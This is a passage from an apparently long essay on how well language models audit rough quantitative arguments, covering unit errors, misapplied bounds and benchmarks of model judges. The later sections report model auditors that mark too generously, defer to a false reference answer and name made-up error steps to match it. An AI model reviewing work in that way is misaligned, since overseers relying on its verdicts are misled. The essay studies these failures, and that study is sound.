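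The fourth column mostly measures how well models keep track of units, and is weaker evidence of whether they would object to a wrong one. The altered steps contain no error, because 240 minutes is 14,400 seconds. A model that continues from there only has to remember which unit the answer should be in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on a similar problem, where it noticed that 10,800 seconds had replaced 180 minutes and went back to minutes. GPT-4o mini answered a question about minutes in seconds, giving 9,600.

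Even as a measure of unit tracking, it probably understates the models' ability. Each problem has a single whole number as its reference answer, but Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't name a unit. If a question only asks how long something will take, a correct answer in seconds may not match the reference. With 100 problems per condition, a gap of a few points could also be due to chance. Only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini's was significant only at the 90% level.

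Comparing the last two columns is more informative. Small models lost far more accuracy to false equations than large ones did, while the losses from converted units depended less on size. With a tenfold increase in size, the fraction of its accuracy that a model kept rose by about 0.19 for false equations and by 0.07 for converted units. The sizes of the commercial models are guesses. The difference may arise because a false equation visibly contradicts itself, whereas a change of unit is a problem only in relation to the question.

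A model that loses track of a unit can give an answer that is wrong by a large factor. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether models give the same answer when a quantity appears in a different form. A Mistral model was right 69.9% of the time when the form required a unit conversion. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. A model would produce this pattern if it counted in a small unit and labelled the result with a larger one, although the outputs don't show the cause. The result covers only one model and four kinds of problem. Scientific notation caused much less trouble in the same tests. Most of the apparent failures with it came from how the grading program read the answers, and after this was corrected the models were right 89% to almost 100% of the time.

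In harder physics, unit errors seem to be a small share of models' mistakes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of 17 models from 2024 and 2025 by type of error. Each model had between zero and six unit or dimensional errors, less than 2% of its total. Misused concepts and faulty mathematics were far more common.

These results don't show that scale errors are rare. The lifetime that was four times too long was classified as a mathematical mistake, and most lost factors of ten presumably would be too. The classification also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. The best model in the benchmark solved only about 29% of the problems, so more basic failures may have crowded out unit errors. The benchmark also tested models on solving problems, not on auditing arguments.

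### Can models find a unit error when asked?

The most direct evidence comes from the worksheets in *MedPhysBench*, where a model has to judge whether a colleague's calculation is correct. Fourteen of the 150 planted errors were unit slips. Gemini 4 Argon flagged all 150 flawed worksheets, including the 14 with unit slips, and only one of the 150 correct ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each missed two flawed worksheets, so each caught at least 12 of the 14 unit slips. These are good results, but 14 cases are too few for a precise estimate. A model that catches 80% of unit slips would still catch all 14 about 4% of the time.

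The worksheets are also easier than the Cerrillos case in one respect, because their inputs never contain planted errors. A model that carries the units through the calculation can rely on every label it starts from, so the results don't show whether it would check the unit of a figure given in litres in a government document.

In a second task, the models saw the same inputs but only the colleague's final result. In seven of the 150 errors in this task, the colleague reported the wrong quantity. Sometimes it was the machine setting for a whole course of radiotherapy instead of for one session, and sometimes it was the dose at a depth of 10 centimetres instead of at the depth where it is highest. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged all 143 other errors but only two of these seven. GPT-6 Luna flagged 141 of the 143 and one of the seven, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon flagged all seven.

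The failures are partly due to a flaw in the benchmark. The prompt didn't repeat which quantity the colleague was supposed to report, and each number was a correct value for some quantity. But readers of real estimates often face the same ambiguity, such as between water withdrawal and water consumption, and a physicist would question a setting of several thousand units for a single session.

Strong models also still make occasional scale errors themselves. The four best models in the benchmark gave 2,100 answers to its calculation problems, and three of those answers were wrong by a factor of ten because of a misplaced decimal point. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 0.07499 gray where the product was 0.7499. Claude Opus 5.5 made the other two errors, and Claude Fable 5.1 made one of the same errors on the same problem, so different models can share even this kind of error.

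### Is the result a plausible size?

Masley checked the water figure just by comparing a result with the range in which such results normally fall. He didn't need the original document or a second estimate of the data centre's use. *MedPhysBench* includes a simple version of this check as a baseline. Without doing any calculation, the baseline flags any result outside the range that contains the middle 95% of correct results for problems of the same type. It caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results.

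The check missed most of the errors because they were small compared with the normal variation between problems. Only 55% of them changed the result by more than 20%. How well such a check catches larger errors depends on how widely the correct values vary. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a result that is ten times too high will fall outside the 95% range about 91% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, that falls to 17%. The hospital's 12 days raised no suspicion because archives vary so much in size and network links vary so much in speed.

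Dividing by 88,000 people made the Cerrillos error visible for the same reason. Municipalities range from villages to large cities, so their total water use varies by several orders of magnitude, and 5 million litres a year would be reasonable for a village of a hundred people. Use per person varies much less. An auditor can often improve a plausibility check by dividing out whatever causes most of the variation.

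Models presumably know roughly how much water a person uses, so they have the knowledge for such a check. The experiments on units described here don't test whether models apply it unprompted, because the input data are correct in all of them.

### Building unit checks into the tools

Another approach is to give the model a separate checker. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) presents a system that performs dimensional analysis from a description of a physics problem. The language model names the quantities involved and writes down the exponents of each one's dimensions, and a single wrong exponent would spoil the result. Ordinary software then applies the Buckingham Π theorem, by which p quantities can be combined into p − r independent pure numbers, where r is the rank of the table of exponents. Flow in a rough pipe involves five quantities: density, speed, diameter, viscosity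 and the roughness of the wall. The rank is 3, which leaves two pure numbers, the Reynolds number and the roughness divided by the diameter.

To prevent this, GPT-5 mini compares the exponents with definitions from a library of 247 physical quantities, and if it finds a conflict, the first model may revise its work once. In 600 trials on ten problems, this raised the success rate from 36.5% to 89% for GPT-4o mini, from 82% to 97% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 96.5% to 98.5% for GPT-5 mini. The corrected mistakes included giving a temperature difference the dimension of time and confusing electrical resistivity with magnetic diffusivity, which share the symbol η.

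The shrinking gains are expected, since a model that already succeeds 96.5% of the time can gain at most 3.5 points. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the library, because GPT-5 mini did all the checking. The two weaker models therefore also had help from a stronger one, and no trial tested that help without the library.

The checker also caused six of 60 trials to fail on a problem about surface roughness. The models' initial exponents were right in all 60, but the checker's corrections and citations were inconsistent. Because the system checks only dimensions, it would not distinguish litres from cubic metres.

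Programs that do calculations also contain unit errors, including those that supply the answers for AI benchmarks. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited the code behind a test of 55 medical calculators and found more than 20 faults. The calculator for HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance, multiplied by a conversion factor where it should have divided. This mistake makes the result wrong by the square of the factor, so a factor of 6 would produce a 36-fold error. Another calculator passed values to a unit converter in the wrong order. A third used 548.66 instead of 584.66 for the molecular weight of bilirubin, and the factor for converting a fentanyl patch to an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4.

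Krohn-Grimberghe found these faults using automated tests, manual review and models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The audit is therefore evidence that a person working with models can find unit errors in code, but it doesn't measure how many the models would have found alone. The data also had unit problems. When GPT-5.2 Thinking worked through 198 problems that a weaker model had failed, it disagreed with the reference answer on 58, and in four of those the patient's notes and the reference used conflicting units.

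Some programming languages can prevent some of these errors by attaching a unit to every number. The compiler then rejects code that adds metres to seconds. Research on this idea goes back at least two decades and includes the recent *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026). Such a system could catch the HOMA-IR fault, because multiplying where one should divide leaves units that don't cancel. It would miss the wrong molecular weight, which has the right unit but is 6% too low.

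*Lean4Physics* (2025) brings units to Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. It defines seven basic units, for time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity, and the rules for calculating with them. A model that writes its argument in this form can't add a length to a time unnoticed. But Lean only checks what follows from the premises. If a premise were that the people of Cerrillos used 5,097,946 litres of water in 2019, Lean would accept a proof that the data centre could use 1,045 times as much.

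## Can models tell when a bound does not apply?

To catch a misapplied bound like the hospital's, an auditor has to check that four features of the bound fit the argument: the conditions under which it holds, its direction, the quantity it limits, and its tightness (how close real cases come to it).

### The four parts of a bound

The Landauer limit is a useful example because estimates of what computers and brains can do often rely on it. It is the smallest amount of heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers its entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this gives

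1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

or about 0.018 electronvolts (eV).

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute lists the conditions for the kT ln 2 formula in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), interview notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The formula assumes two equally probable states and a single heat bath (surroundings at one temperature). With a single heat bath, the general minimum is kT times the drop in entropy. Suppose a bit is 0 in 99.9% of cases. Its entropy is only about 0.011 bits, so the minimum energy needed to erase it is 88 times lower than kT ln 2. The simple formula would overstate the minimum by almost two orders of magnitude.

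The direction of a bound can be hard to get right. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* divides the Sun's power output by the Landauer energy at the temperature of deep space and gets an upper bound of 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second. Its author later added that computers can get around the Landauer limit, so the figure was "just a lower bound". That would mean the figure isn't an upper bound, but it doesn't make it a lower bound. To show that the Solar System could compute at least this fast, one would have to show that a machine could capture all the sunlight and reach the Landauer limit at about 3 kelvin.

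Landauer's limit gives the minimum energy per bit erased, not per bit moved or per calculation. Joseph Carlsmith discusses the difference in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers with current digital designs erases at least 512 bits. If an estimate counted only one Landauer energy for the whole multiplication, its minimum would be 2.7 orders of magnitude too low for those designs. The mistake is similar to treating a synaptic operation as a floating-point operation.

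Tightness matters when someone uses a bound as an estimate. The V100, a chip for AI computing, performs about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) on 300 watts, or 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is a billion times the Landauer energy, so using the limit as an estimate would badly underestimate the chip's energy use. The limit is a much better guide to some biology. Wolpert says that the energy efficiency of computation in ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, is only about two orders of magnitude worse than the limit.

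### A cap is not a minimum

Carlsmith's report includes a "limit method", which tries to cap the computing power needed to match the brain. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, so the number of bits it can erase each second is at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹.

This is an upper bound on erasures. It caps the FLOP/s needed only if a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and can be reproduced with one floating-point operation.

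Neither premise follows from the Landauer limit. Computers can in theory do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, though this is somewhat controversial. For example, factorising the product of two primes can take an enormous number of floating-point operations, but in principle it need not erase any bits, because the product and its factors determine each other.

Carlsmith explains the gap using the example of a bridge. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you know that an old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is made of steel, you can infer very little from the mortar about how many bricks you would need, because a steel bridge can do the work of a great many bricks with hardly any mortar.

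He still thinks the cap is probably right, partly because several experts were confident of it. The arguments he finds most convincing concern the brain's hardware and barely use the Landauer limit. One starts from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, so a brain running on 20 watts can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules a second. Paul Christiano, one of the people Carlsmith consulted, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation. That would lower the cap to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

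Even a sound upper bound doesn't show the minimum compute needed. In a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith points out that counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. Someone who misread the limit method as showing that a computer *needs* 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be almost seven orders of magnitude above his figure. At 2020 prices, his figure would take ten V100 chips costing about $100,000, while the misread bound would take 70 million chips costing $700 billion.

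An auditor could catch the mistake only by noticing that "at most this much is needed" had become "at least this much is needed".

### Does a wire have a minimum energy per millimetre?

A dispute about the energy used by wires shows how hard it can be to decide whether a bound applies. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is nearly as energy-efficient as an ordinary computer could be. If that is right, computers will have little room to improve once they match the brain's efficiency. Cannell takes this as evidence against a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The part of the argument about wires has five steps.

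1. A bit with only the Landauer energy would be wrong half the time. With a larger energy E, the probability of an error falls to e^(−E/kT). At room temperature that is about 2% for 0.1 eV and about 10⁻¹⁷ for 1 eV, so a reliable bit needs about 1 eV.
2. A wire is like a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long. This is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 eV. Each tile dissipates one bit's energy whenever a bit passes through.
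3. One eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and a millimetre contains a million nanometres, so sending a bit one millimetre costs about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Cannell rounds this to 100 femtojoules (fJ) per bit per millimetre. With 0.1 eV per bit, at the price of complex error correction, it would be about 10 fJ.
4. Measured wires on computer chips use tens to hundreds of femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which Cannell calls an "excellent fit".
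5. The brain's wiring is about a billion metres long and carries about 10 bits a second. At the same cost per nanometre it would need about 1 watt, which is within an order of magnitude or so of estimates of what the brain spends on such signals.

Step 2 has the largest effect on the result. If a computer sent one bit along a millimetre of wire and erased it once at the end, the Landauer minimum would be 0.018 eV. Counting 1 eV for every nanometre raises this to a million eV, an increase of more than seven orders of magnitude. Yet the calculation passes every check described so far. The multiplication is correct, the units are right for an energy per bit per distance, and the result is close to measurements.

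Critics objected that the Landauer limit does not imply a length of one nanometre. Cannell notes that atoms in silicon have a similar spacing, but other lengths are just as natural. In replies to critics, Cannell measured larger wires against the average distance an electron travels between collisions (about 40 nanometres in copper). The table shows the result of step 3 for several lengths, all with 1 eV per bit.

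| Length of a tile | Energy per bit per millimetre |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 nm (spacing of conduction electrons in copper) | 800 fJ |
| 0.5 nm (crystal spacing in silicon) | 320 fJ |
| 1 nm (wavelength of a 1 eV electron) | 160 fJ |
| 40 nm (distance between collisions in copper) | 4 fJ |

The choice changes the answer by a factor of 200, so a match with measurements is less impressive than it first appears.

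A more basic objection is that wires lose energy by a different mechanism. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes Steven Byrnes's example of a wire 100 micrometres long. Someone raises the voltage at one end smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals cross the wire in roughly a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises almost equally everywhere. Neighbouring parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no part has to erase an old bit to take on a new one. The Landauer limit therefore gives no reason to assume a minimum energy loss for each nanometre. According to Byrnes, the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length determine all its electrical behaviour.

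Cannell replied that wires on chips use energy mainly because the sender has to charge and discharge the whole wire. Charging it takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Cannell also said that thermal noise limits reliable signalling whatever the mechanism.

This reply seems to weaken the case for a bound. Suppose a wire has a capacitance of 200 femtofarads per millimetre, which is fairly typical on a chip. At 1 volt, charging it takes ½ × 200 × 1² = 100 fJ per millimetre, which explains the measurements without the Landauer limit. At 0.1 volts the same formula gives 1 fJ, while Cannell's model gives 10 fJ, because charging energy is proportional to the square of the voltage and the energy in his model is proportional to the voltage itself. Thermal noise on one millimetre of this wire is only about 0.14 millivolts, so it doesn't prevent engineers from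 using 0.1 volts. They use higher voltages for other reasons, such as the requirements of the transistors at each end.

### The coaxial cable

The most concrete objection was a counterexample from a commenter called spxtr, who worked out how much heat a 100-metre coaxial cable would produce for each bit.

- The cable weakens a 5-gigahertz signal by 10.9 decibels over its length. If 1 watt goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat.
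- The thermal noise at 370 kelvin is kT times the bandwidth of 5 gigahertz, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
- The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data almost without errors: B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal power and N the noise power. Here it comes to about 160 billion bits a second.
- The heat per bit per millimetre is 0.906 watts / (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits a second × 100,000 millimetres), or about 0.06 fJ.

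This is more than a hundred times below the lower end of Cannell's range. (A loss of 10.9 decibels actually leaves 81 milliwatts, not 94, but correcting this changes the final figure by only a few per cent.)

The calculation also depends on a bound. spxtr used the Shannon–Hartley theorem to find the cable's maximum data rate and treated it as the actual rate, so 0.06 fJ is the least heat per bit possible under these conditions. Cannell objected that real coaxial equipment seems to use 1 to 5 fJ. But a claimed physical minimum is wrong if a lower value is physically possible, even if nobody has built equipment that achieves it. At 50 billion bits a second, less than a third of the theoretical maximum, the figure would still be under 0.2 fJ. Even the 1 to 5 fJ that Cannell cited is below the claimed minimum of 10 fJ.

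Cannell's better defence was that he had meant conventional devices that erase information as they work. *Brain Efficiency* does set aside optical and superconducting connections, partly because light-based components are too bulky to fit between transistors. Coaxial cable is also far too thick for a chip or a brain. If the claim covers only thin wires in ordinary chips, the cable isn't a counterexample.

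The narrower claim supports a weaker conclusion, though. When a critic complained that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" sounds much stronger than "near the limits of conventional computers", Cannell agreed that he should be more careful to include the qualification. A limit on conventional devices may be very informative about the next few years of chip design, but it doesn't show what is physically impossible.

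The fit with measured wires also supports the bound less than it seems to. Agreement with data is good evidence for an estimate, but a bound needs evidence that nothing can be lower, and measurements of wires that engineers built for other reasons don't provide it. A reader who treats the match as confirmation has confused a test of how tight the bound is with a test of whether it holds.

A prize contest on the dispute drew more than a hundred comments. The organiser, who judged the entries as a layman, gave $150 each to Byrnes, spxtr, Ege Erdil and DaemonicSigil for new and substantial technical arguments, so the prizes don't settle who was right. The organiser had given a talk on Cannell's view before the contest and ended up "much more skeptical", calling the model of the wire probably invalid but still finding many of the points about computer design sensible. People who supervise AI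 research may often be in a similar position, having to decide which expert-sounding argument to believe when they can't settle the physics themselves.

### Do models check the conditions of a theorem?

The nearest evidence about models comes mostly from mathematical proofs. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on 200 new olympiad-level problems about inequalities, a benchmark called IneqMath. Some of the problems ask for the tightest possible bound. A simple example is to find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. (The answer is 2.)

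One language-model judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked the steps for one kind of flaw. A solution had to pass all five checks. The table shows how often each step judge agreed with human labels on a development set, and the average share of the models' solutions that failed its check.

| Judge | What it looks for | Agreement with humans | Solutions that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
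| Toy case | A general conclusion drawn from a few examples | 91% | 59.7% |
| Logical gap | A missing or unjustified step | 96% | 85.0% |
| Approximation | A rounded number where the proof needs an exact one | 96% | 26.9% |
| Computation | An arithmetic error | 71% | 6.8% |

Many solutions with correct answers failed these checks. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. The models are from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date. Still, the low rate of arithmetic errors suggests that even these models' proofs mostly failed in places where a calculator wouldn't help.

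None of the four judges specifically checks whether a theorem's conditions hold. The logical-gap judge might flag a theorem used where it doesn't apply, but its results combine that mistake with every other unjustified step, so a high score doesn't show that it can detect misapplied theorems.

In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues gave models one or two of the theorems most common in the training problems, without checking that they suited the problem. On a subset of 40 problems, this lowered the accuracy of Grok 3 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini but helped stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that the weaker models misapplied the theorems or were distracted by them. When o3-mini instead received theorems known to be relevant, its accuracy rose by up to 11 points.

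Checking conditions mechanically would cause false alarms too. One worked solution in the IneqMath training set uses Minkowski's inequality, which the dataset states only for positive numbers. The problem allows a, b and c to be any real numbers, so the terms in the solution can be negative, which violates the stated condition. The step is still correct because it uses the version with squares and square roots. This version amounts to saying that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, and it holds for negative numbers as well. An auditor has to know both whether the condition holds and whether the argument needs it.

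*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar example from graph theory. The problem assumes that, in a network of n points, every set of exactly n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, where α is a positive constant. A proof that applies this bound directly to a larger set goes beyond the assumption, but is easy to repair. The bound holds for any n/2 points chosen from the larger set, and adding the remaining points can't remove neighbours. Under the marking scheme, this is a small mistake and the proof gets 0.75 out of 1. The same repair would be impossible for a set of fewer than n/2 points.

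The benchmark contains 272 university-level problems of this sort. PhD-level experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs written by five models, and seven models marked the same proofs. Several of these seven were too generous. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 marked 0.18 higher than the experts, DeepSeek-V3 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, compared with 67.7% for the experts.

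Generous marking is worrying in an auditor because it means missing faults. The models also had detailed marking schemes, and the one for the graph problem listed the misused hypothesis as a possible fault. An auditor of a new argument wouldn't have that help. But the averages cover every kind of fault, so they don't show how often a model overlooked a misapplied hypothesis.

Models have found misapplied inequalities in real research. Before the deadline for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Google offered authors feedback from a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that it found calculation errors, gaps in proofs and "incorrect application of inequalities". One author who used the tool said it found a simple mistake that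 made a proof entirely wrong and that the authors had missed for months.

The tool can evidently find this kind of flaw, but the results don't show how reliably. The evaluation was a survey with just over 100 respondents, and 97% of those who agreed to publication found the feedback helpful. The survey can't measure recall, because authors can't report a mistake that both they and the tool missed. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, although the tool sometimes made things up and had trouble with complex notation. The authors could filter out such comments because they knew their own proofs well. This would be harder for a reader who wanted the tool's help because the proof was too difficult.

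### Do models notice when a familiar law stops working?

Models often choose the wrong law when solving physics problems, or misapply the right one. Misused concepts were the most common type among the condensed-matter errors that Wang and colleagues classified. This category is broader than misapplied bounds because it also includes choosing an entirely unsuitable principle.

GPT-5.6-Sol's failure on the exploding projectile problem is a clearer case. The model used a centre-of-mass argument that is correct only under a condition the problem didn't meet. It made few real errors, so the best models may rarely make such mistakes on exam-style questions. But these questions usually resemble ones the models saw in training, where the familiar law is nearly always the right one.

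Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, deliberately made familiar laws fail. The experiment described three worlds in everyday language. In one of them, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had to work through four stages:

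1. infer rules from 10 to 12 observations;
2. restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to use;
3. use them to make numerical predictions about new situations;
4. review the earlier stages for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session that received only the text of the model's earlier answers. Claude and GPT models judged the results, and a person decided where they disagreed too often. The three models together passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World.

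In Decay World the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the ratio wrong because they went back to ordinary physics. The F = mv world shows how this can happen. If a constant force pushes an object from rest in our world, the distance it covers grows with the square of the time. If F = mv, the object moves at a constant speed, so the distance grows in proportion to the time. Both laws predict that the object goes further in a longer time, but if the time grows a hundredfold, the distance grows by a factor of 10,000 in our world and 100 in the F = mv world.

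This kind of error is bad for order-of-magnitude arguments because a reader who checks only whether the result changes in the right direction won't notice it, and because it grows the further the argument extrapolates.

In the last stage, the models reviewed their own work and wrongly reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. Zhang ran only 15 trials per world, and a different model might be better at finding the errors. The worlds also differ from ordinary cases of misapplied bounds, because a model has to learn a new law and keep using it, whereas an auditor often only has to remember that an old law has limits. Still, both tasks require a model to resist using a familiar formula, which these models often failed to do.

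### What a test on rough estimates would need

Checks that work for proofs would need adjusting for rough estimates. IneqMath's approximation judge flags a proof that replaces √2 with 1.414, but in a Fermi estimate even replacing it with 1 would usually be fine. A judge that strict would flag nearly every sound estimate, which would make it useless. A strict check for generalizing from a few examples seems to transfer better, because that mistake is no safer in a rough argument.

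Conditions are also harder to find in rough arguments. Mathematicians normally write a theorem's conditions next to it, so an auditor can check them one by one. The hospital's argument includes the speed of its link, 1 gigabit a second, but not the possibility of moving the archive by road, so an auditor has to think of that. Language models can certainly answer questions about hard drives and vans, but they might not bring them up when checking a calculation.

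A direct test could start from one sound claim and change one part of the bound at a time. The table does this with Carlsmith's calculation, keeping the same number throughout.

| Part changed | Claim | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on 20 watts at 310 kelvin. | Nothing |
| Conditions | A computer at 3 kelvin can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on 20 watts. | The limit depends on temperature and would be about 100 times higher. |
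| Direction | A computer needs at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain. | A cap on what is enough has become a minimum. |
| Quantity | The Landauer limit proves that 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. | The limit applies to erased bits, and the step to FLOP/s needs more premises. |
| Tightness | The brain erases about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. | The real number could be far lower. |

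The sound version measures specificity. The test should also include harmless violations, like the one in the graph proof, to see whether a model can tell a missing detail from a false conclusion. None of the experiments described here measures recall and specificity on cases like these, so we don't know how well current models would do.

Such a test would still be easier than the wire dispute. The question writers would know which claims were false, whereas Cannell and his critics disagreed about whether a bound existed.

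## Do models check the argument or only its conclusion?

A rough estimate can have a reasonable total even if one of its steps is wrong. If it contains two tenfold errors, each equally likely to raise or lower the total, they cancel half the time. An error can also be too small to change the conclusion. Suppose the hospital only wants to know whether copying its archive will take more than a week. The unit error cuts the estimate from 90 days to 12, but both are longer than a week.

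Such errors do harm when somebody reuses the argument. Suppose the hospital's estimate assumes ten times too many scans and a link ten times too fast, so the errors cancel and the total is right. If an engineer later corrects only the link speed, the total becomes ten times too high.

### Finding the first false step in physics solutions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* provides the best evidence on whether models check the steps. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models audit 237 labelled solutions to 79 hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each answered every question in numbered steps, and they made all the errors themselves. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but a false step.

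Each auditor had to decide whether a solution contained a false step and, if so, name the first one. The table shows the results when the auditors didn't have the reference answer.

| Auditor | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
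| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |

The mean balanced accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two models were far ahead of the rest. Anthropic's Fable 5 missed about a quarter of the flawed solutions but rarely flagged a sound one. DeepSeek's model had the highest recall only because it flagged almost everything.

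The auditors were much worse at locating errors. On average, they named the right step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions, an earlier step in 15%, and a later step in 21%. They missed the flaw altogether in 38%. Choosing a random step in each solution they flagged would have scored about 8%.

Showing the auditors one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, made them slightly worse. Mean balanced accuracy fell to 61.4% and localisation to 19.6%. One reason may be that each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm. Another may be that the auditors could no longer see the solution's conclusion.

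### What changes when the auditor knows the answer?

In another condition, the auditors also received the reference answer, labeled as known to be correct, with a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%.

Nearly all the improvement in recall came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 29.9 percentage points, from about 65% to 95%. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, recall fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 points, so the answer may not have hurt recall on these solutions, but there is no evidence that it helped.

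An auditor can get most of this gain without reading the reasoning. A program that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, miss the other 24, and never flag a sound one. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8%, higher than Fable 5's without the reference answer.

Giving models the reference answer also hid large differences in skill. With it, Qwen3 32B's recall on wrong-answer solutions was 96%, close to Fable 5's 99%, although without it Qwen3 32B was barely better than chance overall. On solutions with correct answers, where comparing answers doesn't help, the eight models' mean balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the reference and 59.7% with it.

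Giving models the answer did help them somewhat with locating errors. Their localisation rate rose from 26.1% to 37.9%, and to 41.8% when they first gave a verdict without the answer and then revised it. But the share of flawed solutions that they flagged too late also rose, from 21% to 35%. Models that worked backwards from a wrong answer would produce this pattern, though the experiment can't show that these models did so.

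### What if the reference answer is wrong?

In an experiment with seven of the models, Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt called correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own wrong answer as the reference. The models flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no reference answer.

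The false reference answer even made models pass solutions whose errors they had found without a reference. In 177 cases, a model named the exact first error when it had no reference answer. Models passed the solution in only 2 of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

The reverse experiment used 50 sound solutions and a wrong reference answer. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 cases where the wrong reference turned a pass into a flag, the model reported an error in a middle step, not in the conclusion. The models presumably detected a conflict with the reference and then picked a step to fault. An error report that names a specific step is therefore weak evidence that the model found a problem there.

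Stronger models also flagged far fewer wrong solutions when the prompt included a false reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% without a reference and 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. Trusting an answer that the prompt calls correct can be reasonable, but it is dangerous when references contain errors. Of the 99 exam questions that the physicists reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically faulty.

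Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found similar deference outside physics. Their judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such answers. When it was also given a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete reversed most of the drop for these three models but also brought back some false alarms.

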